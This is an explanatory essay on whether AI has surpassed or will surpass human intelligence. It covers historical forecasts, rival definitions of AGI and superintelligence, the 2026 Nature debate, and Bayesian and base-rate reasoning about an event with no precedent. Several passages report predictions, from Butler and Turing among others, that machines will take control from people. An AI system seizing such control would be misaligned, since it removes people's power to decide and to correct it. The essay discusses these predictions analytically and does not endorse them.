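# Have machines ever overtaken humanity, and what evidence bears on whether AI will surpass human intelligence?

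## The question and the demand for a precedent

Computer scientists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence. Those who doubt it often ask for a precedent, a past event similar enough to this one to bear on its probability. They want to see a case in which machines have overtaken humanity, or at least a scientific paper that demonstrates it.

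No documented case shows machines surpassing people in general, though there are many undisputed cases of machines surpassing people at single tasks, such as arithmetic. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the newer and contested argument that large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have already reached general human level. Their piece appeared in *Nature*, but only as an invited comment, and it claims that machines have matched people, not that they have surpassed them.

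People who make this demand want different things. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a paper. Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023) reproduces his question to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI: which is the leading attempt to publish a canonical, refereed paper on AGI risk in a leading science journal, with a formal model or calibration that shows the risk to be fairly high? (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that roughly matches a typical person across most cognitive tasks, though authors set the bar differently.) GPT-4 replied that no single paper had that standing. A chatbot's reply is poor evidence about what a literature contains, despite what the post's title implies, but it is fair to ask for such a paper from anyone who claims that a risk is high.

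The computer scientist Cal Newport instead wants an explanation of how anyone would build superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he objects to an interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, went straight to its consequences without explaining how it would be built. Newport compares him to a speaker at a bioethics conference who proposes fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first explaining why he expects the dinosaur.

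One reader, a safety researcher who himself doubts that language models lead to superintelligence, replied to the post that the comparison ignores how much effort is going into AI. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them thought it would take fifteen years rather than five, it would be sensible to discuss fences. This is a decent argument for planning but a weaker one for expecting success, since people have also worked for decades on fusion power, an example another reader raised, without yet making it practical.

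### Three separate claims

People who ask for a precedent tend to treat three claims as one: that machines have overtaken people, that they will, and that people would come to harm if they did. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, opened an April 2017 essay in the online magazine Backchannel with the question his audiences ask most often, which is whether it is true, as they have heard, that AIs will become so much smarter than people that they will take all the jobs and resources and humans will go extinct. The question combines forecasts about ability, the economy and survival, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

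The first claim can be checked against the historical record. The second is a forecast, and the lack of a precedent counts against it more if past machines closely resemble future ones. The third depends on what the machines would do and how people would respond, so the first two don't settle it. A system could do great damage while remaining worse than people at most things, or exceed people at nearly everything and leave them better off. Cowen's request was about harm, while Newport complained that Yudkowsky had argued for the third claim and assumed the second. The question of whether machines have surpassed people or will do so involves only the first two claims, and both depend on what "overtaking" means. Machines could exceed people at single tasks, exceed them in general ability, replace them as workers, or have more control over what happens.

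### Butler, Turing and Good

The forecast that machines will surpass humans is much older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as the dominant one on earth. He thought that people were making it themselves. He compared the simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, and argued that machines had advanced far faster than animals and plants. Usefulness to people, he thought, had shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things, and people were now adding a self-regulating power that would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected that, over the ages, people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

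Butler treated losing control to machines as separate from being harmed by them. He expected people to be better off, on the whole, under machines, which would treat them kindly because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still called for every machine to be destroyed. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant. According to John Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, Butler reused the letter as the chapter "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence.

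The mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer before anyone built one, also cited *Erewhon*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) said that machines would probably soon outstrip human powers once they had begun to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described. The second prediction needs a separate argument, because machines that think better than people would not necessarily rule them.

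Many later writers start from a definition by the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

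Good also addressed an objection that the engineer B. V. Bowden had made on British television in 1962, that nobody would bother to build a machine with the intelligence of a man because the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human intelligence would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no derivation for that figure, although his argument depends on it to get from a machine that equals people to one that far exceeds them.

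Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, though he admitted that his conclusions were mostly opinion, as they had to be in a paper on such a subject at that time. The century ended without one. This counts against his timing and, more widely, against confident dates. It does not test his argument about what would follow if somebody built such a machine, because nobody had.

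A newspaper article in January 2022 suggested that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind current AI, responded in *Superintelligence* that researchers had no consensus about the future pace of advances and no scientific basis for predictions of that kind, since research can stall on a problem for a long time or move quickly. He was objecting to the timetable, and a person can share that objection while still expecting machines to exceed people in general ability eventually.

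### Kelly's complaint

Kelly's essay of 2017 is a clear statement of the view that the whole expectation lacks evidence. He found five assumptions behind the idea that superhuman AI would soon arrive:

1. AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate.
2. Engineers will make it into a general-purpose intelligence like the human one.
3. They can make human intelligence in silicon.
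4. Intelligence can expand without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most human problems.

None of these, he wrote, rested on any evidence to date.

Kelly argued mainly that intelligence has many dimensions, which would leave "smarter than humans" without a clear meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and in that one kind of cognition it beats any person. Kelly granted that machines already beat people at particular kinds of thinking, as calculators do at arithmetic and search engines do at recall. He expected this pattern to last because of the engineering principle that no design can optimise everything at once. As a precedent, he cited two hundred years of industry, after which machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any individual, but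 no single machine can beat an average person at everything he or she does.

The observation about industry is correct and relevant to general ability in a single machine. It is less reassuring about jobs, because an employer who can buy a different machine for each task doesn't need one that does them all.

Kelly asked AI experts whether progress in AI was exponential. They agreed that it was not, and that they had no metric for intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of exponential progress, told him that AI advances by levels, and that each added level takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithmic complexity. Kelly concluded that the inputs to AI were growing exponentially while the output rose one step at a time.

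However, machines could still come to exceed people in general ability even if three of the five assumptions were false. A slow rise would also pass the human level, only later. A ceiling on intelligence would prevent this only if it lay at or near the human level. Kelly asked why people could not already be at the maximum, but he offered no more evidence for that than he had found for the opposite view. Whether a superintelligence could cure cancer is a question about what happens after machines have surpassed people.

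Kelly's argument therefore depends on his points about generality and silicon. On silicon, he argued that only something close to living tissue would think in a very human way, and that making a person takes just nine months, which is more or less the objection Bowden raised in 1962. This is an argument against copying the human mind, but a very different kind of mind might still outperform people, and Kelly himself expected artificial minds to exceed human thinking in many dimensions. He conceded at the end that he could be wrong, and that the chance of a runaway superintelligence was greater than zero but, on the evidence then available, very small.

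### What has changed since 2017

Kelly was writing in 2017, a few weeks before researchers at Google published the transformer, the program design behind today's language models. A language model is a program that engineers train on an enormous body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its predictions. To answer a question, the model produces one fragment of text after another, each based on everything before it. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, work through problems in steps and operate other software. They don't need separate programs for law and French, because the same model attempts both. Kelly predicted that no AI would be general purpose, and language models have challenged that prediction more than any other claim in his essay.

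Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, write that human-level AGI has gone in a decade from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. They list recent feats by AI: a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow; the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks; and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel that AI found, validated and drafted repairs for. Much of that list rests on OpenAI's reports about its own systems, and some other entries are only candidate results. Each feat is also a success at only one kind of task. Genewein and colleagues still place human-level AGI in the future, and they reserve the term superintelligence for a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

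Kelly's remark about inputs has held up better. Genewein and colleagues split the growth in inputs into three factors, all of which they treat as uncertain. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well programs use it.

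They leave open how much the increase in effective compute raises ability. If each further step in ability takes exponentially more effective compute, ability grows linearly, which is roughly what Kurzweil told Kelly. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows exponentially. They cite the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by Bengio, as evidence that scores on many tests have risen at an accelerating rate in recent years, and they infer that ability has lately grown faster than linearly. So "zero evidence" is no longer a fair description of the record on performance, although these are scores on particular tests and there is still no general metric for intelligence.

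### Comparing machines with people

In place of such a metric, researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might contain a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, with each system scored by how many it gets right. Comparing the systems with people also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks.

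The Turing test, which Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game", shows why the baseline matters. Judges hold conversations by text and decide whether they have been talking to a person. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a March 2025 finding by researchers at its San Diego campus that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without the human baseline. The judges recognised actual humans as human much less often, so the model clearly exceeded people at passing for a person in a text conversation, though the result gives little information about anything else. The choice of people matters too. A claim that a system "beats humans" means little unless it specifies which humans, because the system may beat a group of students and lose to specialists.

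Tests of current AI against people are one of six kinds of evidence on whether machines have surpassed people or will. Three more come from history: the record of machines passing people at single tasks, what happened to the workers and horses that machines displaced, and the development of general-purpose technologies such as steam and electricity, which spread widely, kept improving and led to further inventions. The other two are theoretical arguments like Good's and expert forecasts.

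## What "overtaking" could mean

Machines have overtaken humans at a *single task* when a machine does it better than people, as a calculator does long division. They overtake humans in *general ability* when one system does better than people at most tasks that require thought. *Economic replacement* means employers use machines for most of the work they once paid people to do. Machines overtake humans in *control* when events depend more on what machines do than on what people decide, and people can't take back the power to decide.

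Each of these could happen without the others. IBM's Deep Blue played chess better than nearly everyone alive but could do nothing else. Employers could replace most workers with thousands of specialised machines that had no general ability, and the machines' owners would still be in charge. Machines with general ability might not replace workers either. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on how to define AGI, points out that people may have legal, ethical or social reasons not to use a system for work it could do. The system might also cost more than the workers.

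Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from ability for a similar reason. Their scale of autonomy runs from people doing everything themselves, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work, to AI that acts on its own. More able systems make more of these arrangements possible, but people still choose among them, so a system could outperform everyone at everything and only answer questions. Turing expected such machines to take control anyway, but that is a prediction about their behavior, not part of the definition of ability.

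Control could also pass to machines that are worse than people at most things. An army might let a mediocre program decide when to launch missiles because it reacts in milliseconds. People would still do nearly all the world's work, and do it better than machines, but they would no longer make the most important decision.

Researchers can test whether machines outperform people at a single task by holding a contest, and whether machines have replaced people economically by measuring employment and wages. General ability is harder to compare because researchers must first decide how much weight to give each of many different abilities.

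### A single scale for intelligence

Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. A decade earlier, Legg and Hutter (2007) had proposed a formula in *Universal Intelligence* that would place any agent, whether a person, animal or program, on one scale. They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and took the common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

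An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it guesses right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins were biased, an intelligent agent would notice after a while and change its guess.

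Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which they treat as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
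- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
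- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the sum of the weighted rewards.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted an agent to do better on average if it expects simple patterns.

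Deep Blue does badly on this scale. It would get a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue would get little reward anywhere else. A very basic program that only records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it could exploit simple regularities in many environments.

However, nobody can compute the score exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". More computation can bring an approximation closer to the true value, but nobody can tell in general how close it is.

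The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* makes a more basic objection. It supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which the weights on those environments are only one choice among many.

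Legg and Hutter also don't know how a person would score. The human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would do very well against some learning programs. The formula answers Kelly's objection in principle, because it shows how many kinds of ability could be combined into one number, but nobody can use it to find out whether machines have overtaken humans in general ability.

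### Levels of AGI and the bar for superintelligence

Morris and colleagues compare systems directly with people. They reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed levels based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The levels depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, and don't require physical tasks. Above the lowest level, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, those are adults who are literate and fluent in the language.

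| Level | Performance required | Examples at narrow tasks | General systems, as of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
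| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues want the tasks to include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but they don't list the tasks or set a pass mark. They expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a classification of human cognitive abilities an AGI should match, which would provide part of what is missing.

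The levels help translate between rival definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that work largely on their own and outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to their Exceptional level. An older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, matches their Competent level. Two people who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore expect the same progress but have different levels in mind.

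Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for the Competent level, which roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They set superintelligence well above Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level, which a system could reach by beating every individual. Their superintelligence would reliably beat hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. Each group would supply more than 100,000 years of expert labour, about as much as an entire specialised research field could. The system would also need to finish perhaps ten times faster, and to do all this for virtually every kind of task people care about.

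That leaves a wide gap between AGI and superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that only matches experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, but they place it in this gap. Far above their threshold for superintelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score and that no computer can run exactly.

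### Problems with the human standard

All of these definitions except Legg and Hutter's compare machines with humans, so the answer depends on which humans are chosen. A system that writes ten working lines of code already programs better than the typical adult, who can't program at all. A system that beats the best individual programmer may still do worse than a company of programmers.

It also matters whether the people being compared with machines may use tools. Morris and colleagues leave this open and suggest that the answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver assistance, since such a driver would otherwise be on the road. The same reasoning applies to economic replacement, where the alternative to the machine is a worker who uses a computer. For general ability, an unaided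 person seems the more natural comparison, although hardly anyone does serious intellectual work unaided.

The human standard rises over time as tools, textbooks and education improve. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore limit their imaginary experts to the technology of 2010. They also considered defining superintelligence by "human obsolescence", the point at which a system performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. They rejected this partly because the bar could be much higher if people with AI assistance stay useful for a long time. They also thought the name was misleading, since the system would still need people to direct it towards results people find worthwhile.

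The meaning of "intelligence" can also shift. In *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity* (Stone, 2025), Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, gives chess as an example. In the early 1990s, many experts thought that playing at grandmaster level would take human-like intelligence. Then Deep Blue did it by brute-force search, and people changed their definition. If they did this after every success, no machine could ever count as having overtaken humans in general ability. But the experts had also learned from Deep Blue that a machine can play chess superbly without being good at much else.

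The unevenness of machine abilities causes the most trouble in practice. Researchers call current AI "jagged" because it is, as Todd puts it in *Do we already have AGI?*, superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. People are uneven too, but psychologists find that those who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. A single factor, which psychologists call "general intelligence", typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores.

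In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern among language models. On a set of four tests, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. If this is right, a high score on one test has become a worse guide to the rest of a model's abilities. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats his results as provisional.

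### One system, several verdicts

Suppose engineers test a system on 100 office and laboratory tasks against adults who do those tasks for a living. The system beats 95% of these workers on 90 of the tasks. On the other ten, which include running a project for several months and learning an unfamiliar job from a colleague, it loses to nearly all of them.

If overtaking humans in general ability means doing better than the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, this system has easily done so. It would even reach Morris and colleagues' Expert level, if 90 tasks out of 100 are enough. But they leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. If those tasks are compulsory, the system doesn't reach even the Competent level. It also falls far short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, because at ten of the tasks it loses to ordinary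 professionals working alone.

Whether the system meets OpenAI's definition depends on how jobs combine tasks. If most jobs include at least one of the ten tasks the system is bad at, it could do most of the work in those jobs and still be unable to take them over. People can accept all 100 scores and still reach different verdicts, so further testing wouldn't settle the disagreement.

Now suppose the engineers repeat the test but let the adults use last year's AI tools, and the system then beats only 40% of them on the 90 tasks. The system has dropped below the Competent level even though it hasn't changed.

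### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

The *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues, who are two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, makes the most prominent recent case that current AI has reached the human level. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post and discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they start from a common informal definition of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They deny that any exact threshold exists, but they hold that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it.

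They look for both breadth, meaning ability in fields as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each field. Johnson reports that they don't demand perfection or mastery of every subject, because no individual person has either. A system also doesn't have to work like a brain or outperform people.

They then sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation. The expert tier is winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier is making revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best language models have met the first two tiers, and point out that hardly any humans would meet the third.

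People can't look inside one another's heads, so they conclude that a colleague is intelligent because that best explains what she says and how she solves problems. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, and add that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have provided.

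Much of the comment answers objections:

- Language models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked.
- Language models have no bodies. People would still call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.
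- Language models make things up. People also have false memories and state them with confidence.
- Language models need far more data than children do. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.
- Language models have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues think that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed.

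The answer about chess is the weakest of these. It works for a skill someone already has, but if the rules changed, the player who learns in a year would soon be far ahead. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills as essential to generality, and on that view slow learning is a gap in general ability. Daniel Story, commenting on the Daily Nous post, objected to the answer about bodies because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss controlling a body, which humans can do, as a human-centred bias.

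The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. He argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. People infer intelligence from a person's behaviour partly because they know that the person has a human brain and isn't cheating. They know very different things about how a language model came about, so the same behaviour supports a different conclusion. When a reader asked whether any performance could change his mind, Maudlin said that output alone never could.

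### The published replies

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by changing what AGI means. Their reply appeared on the website of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, and *Nature* published a shorter version. Citing Legg and Hutter, they say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. High benchmark scores don't establish such competence, since developers can train systems on material that closely resembles the tests.

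They add that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason abstractly. In a more recent comparison, language models often gave news sources the same final ratings as human judges did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the models tended to answer confidently, while people tended to withhold judgment.

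The complaint about definitions is only partly convincing. Morris and colleagues trace the popular use of "AGI" to Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. That description is close to the definition in the *Nature* comment. Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't support the argument about processes, because it scores an agent only on the rewards its behaviour earns, regardless of how the agent works inside.

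The comparison of news ratings is stronger evidence, because overconfidence on thin evidence is a difference in behaviour that matters outside the test. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Productivity gains depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. In a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box, because nobody fully understands how it produces behaviour. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text, which Vannacci considers a sufficient explanation of what the models do. He thinks that establishing AGI would require evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain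 its behaviour.

It is hard to see how any machine could pass this test, since a complete account of its mechanism would explain all its behaviour, however impressive. People would fail it too if neuroscientists could fully explain how the brain produces behaviour. We can also know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a particular problem. Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

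### Disagreements about facts and about words

A complete record of what current models can and can't do would settle some of the disagreements between the two sides. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think models break down when conditions differ modestly from those of a test, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and rely on people to set up and correct their work. Chen and colleagues think the models show the flexible competence typical of human thought. These disagreements are about facts, and the answer can change with each new model.

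Maudlin and Vannacci could accept every entry in the record and still deny that the models are intelligent. The record also wouldn't settle whether intelligence requires a body or goals of one's own. These disagreements are about what the word "intelligence" should cover. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to the *Nature* comment, criticizes the comment for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI" and concludes that the question itself is the bigger problem.

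A machine that did better than people at nearly every cognitive task would have overtaken them in general ability, even if people still disagreed about whether to call it intelligent. How the machine works still matters as evidence, because a system that gets the right answers by an unusual method may fail in unexpected cases, and nobody can test every case in advance.

In January 2026, shortly before the *Nature* comment appeared, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. It is unclear whether he had a higher standard than Chen and colleagues, a lower opinion of the same systems, or both. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away. She expects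 AI to meet the different definitions of AGI at widely spaced times because its abilities are so uneven.

Bengio goes further and doubts that there will be a date at all. He told Stone in 2025 that models kept improving on every benchmark but could plan only "at the level of a child", though the best were improving quickly at that too. He said of crossing the threshold of AGI that, because of this unevenness, "there might never be such a moment". Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in February 2026 and suggested forgetting AGI as the next big thing if systems stay this uneven. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

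Machines could still overtake humans in general ability without passing them in every ability at once. If all their abilities kept improving, each would eventually pass the human level, but the last might do so decades after the first. In between, machines would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, as they have been since long before computers existed.

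## Whether there can be evidence for something that has never happened

People who demand a precedent assume that the lack of an undisputed past case, whether for general ability, economic replacement or control, is a reason to doubt the forecast. The strictest version of this assumption is that nobody should expect an event unless something like it has already happened, which would mean that nobody in 1960 should have expected a moon landing.

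A milder form of the argument is sensible. If something could have happened for a long time and hasn't, that is a reason to think it less likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong the reason is.

### What an empty record counts against

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. $P(E \mid H)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(E)$ is how probable it is on average across all the hypotheses. $P(H \mid E)$ is the revised probability.

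Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses. The first is that machines can never overtake people in general ability. The second is that they can, and that each decade since the mid-1950s has had a 10% chance of bringing it about. The chance of seven decades without the event is 100% under the first hypothesis and 0.9⁷, or about 48%, under the second. The person should now give the second hypothesis a probability of 0.48 / (0.48 + 1), or about 32%.

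So seventy years without the event reduce the hypothesis's probability by about a third. For a bolder hypothesis, which gives the event a 50% chance of happening each decade, the same calculation reduces the probability from 50% to less than 1%.

A third hypothesis is that machines will overtake people but need more computing power than anyone could have bought before 2030. If either this or the hypothesis that overtaking is impossible were true, we would expect an empty record, so the record doesn't favor one over the other. Someone who gives equal probability to impossibility, a 10% chance per decade, and "not before 2030" starts with a 67% chance that machines will eventually overtake people, and the empty record lowers it to 60%. The absence of past overtaking is evidence only against hypotheses that gave it some chance of happening by now, and the higher that chance, the stronger the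 evidence.

If a hypothesis always puts the event in the future, the fact that it hasn't happened yet cannot count against the hypothesis. Forecasters can abuse this by moving the date each time it passes, but they still need an independent reason for each new date.

### The rule of succession

The 10% in that example was an assumption. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for cases where nobody knows the chance. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explains the rule with Laplace's own example, in which someone knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the past $N$ days. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that all values of that chance between 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start. The probability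 of another sunrise is then $(N+1)/(N+2)$, which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

For an event that has never happened, the same rule gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ in the next year after $n$ years without it. The chance that it happens at some point in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years have passed since then, so the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But someone could just as well start counting in 1769, when James Watt patented his improved steam engine and people had begun to replace muscle with machinery in earnest. There have then been 257 years without the event, and the chance drops to 10/268, or about 4%.

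The two calculations use the same facts about AI and differ only in whether they count the 187 years before 1956 as failed trials. A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and the *base rate* is how often the outcome has occurred in that class. The base rate is zero in both classes, but zero out of 257 is stronger evidence against the outcome than zero out of 70. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference-class problem.

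### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson thinks Laplace's rule makes AGI seem much too likely. Before any trials, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. Few large research projects succeed in their first year, and someone in 1956 could have known that. These figures also depend on how long each trial is. With two-year trials, the ten-year chance is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%.

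His replacement has four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success in the first trial, which reflects how hard the project looked before anyone began.
- The *number of virtual successes* controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If the annual chance starts at 1/100, then a century of failure takes it to 1/200 with one virtual success but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson mostly uses one.
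- The *start time* is when failures begin to count.
- The *trial definition* is what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year or a given increase in computing power.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of $1/N$, the chance of success in the next year after $n$ failures is $1/(N+n)$. Laplace's rule is the special case where $N$ is 2. Davidson's central value for $N$ is 300, so seventy failed years lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. The chance of success in the next ten years is then about 2.6% if failures are counted from 1956 and 1.8% if they are counted from 1769. The start date now matters much less, because someone who expected a long project learns little from a few decades of failure.

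The difficulty has moved to the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
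| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first class he lists 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, which he tries to correct for in the conservative figure. For the third class he assumes that two such transformations have happened, though he admits that no past case may have had an impact comparable to AGI's. He has the best data for mathematical conjectures, which he thinks resemble AGI least. He calls all four arguments fairly weak.

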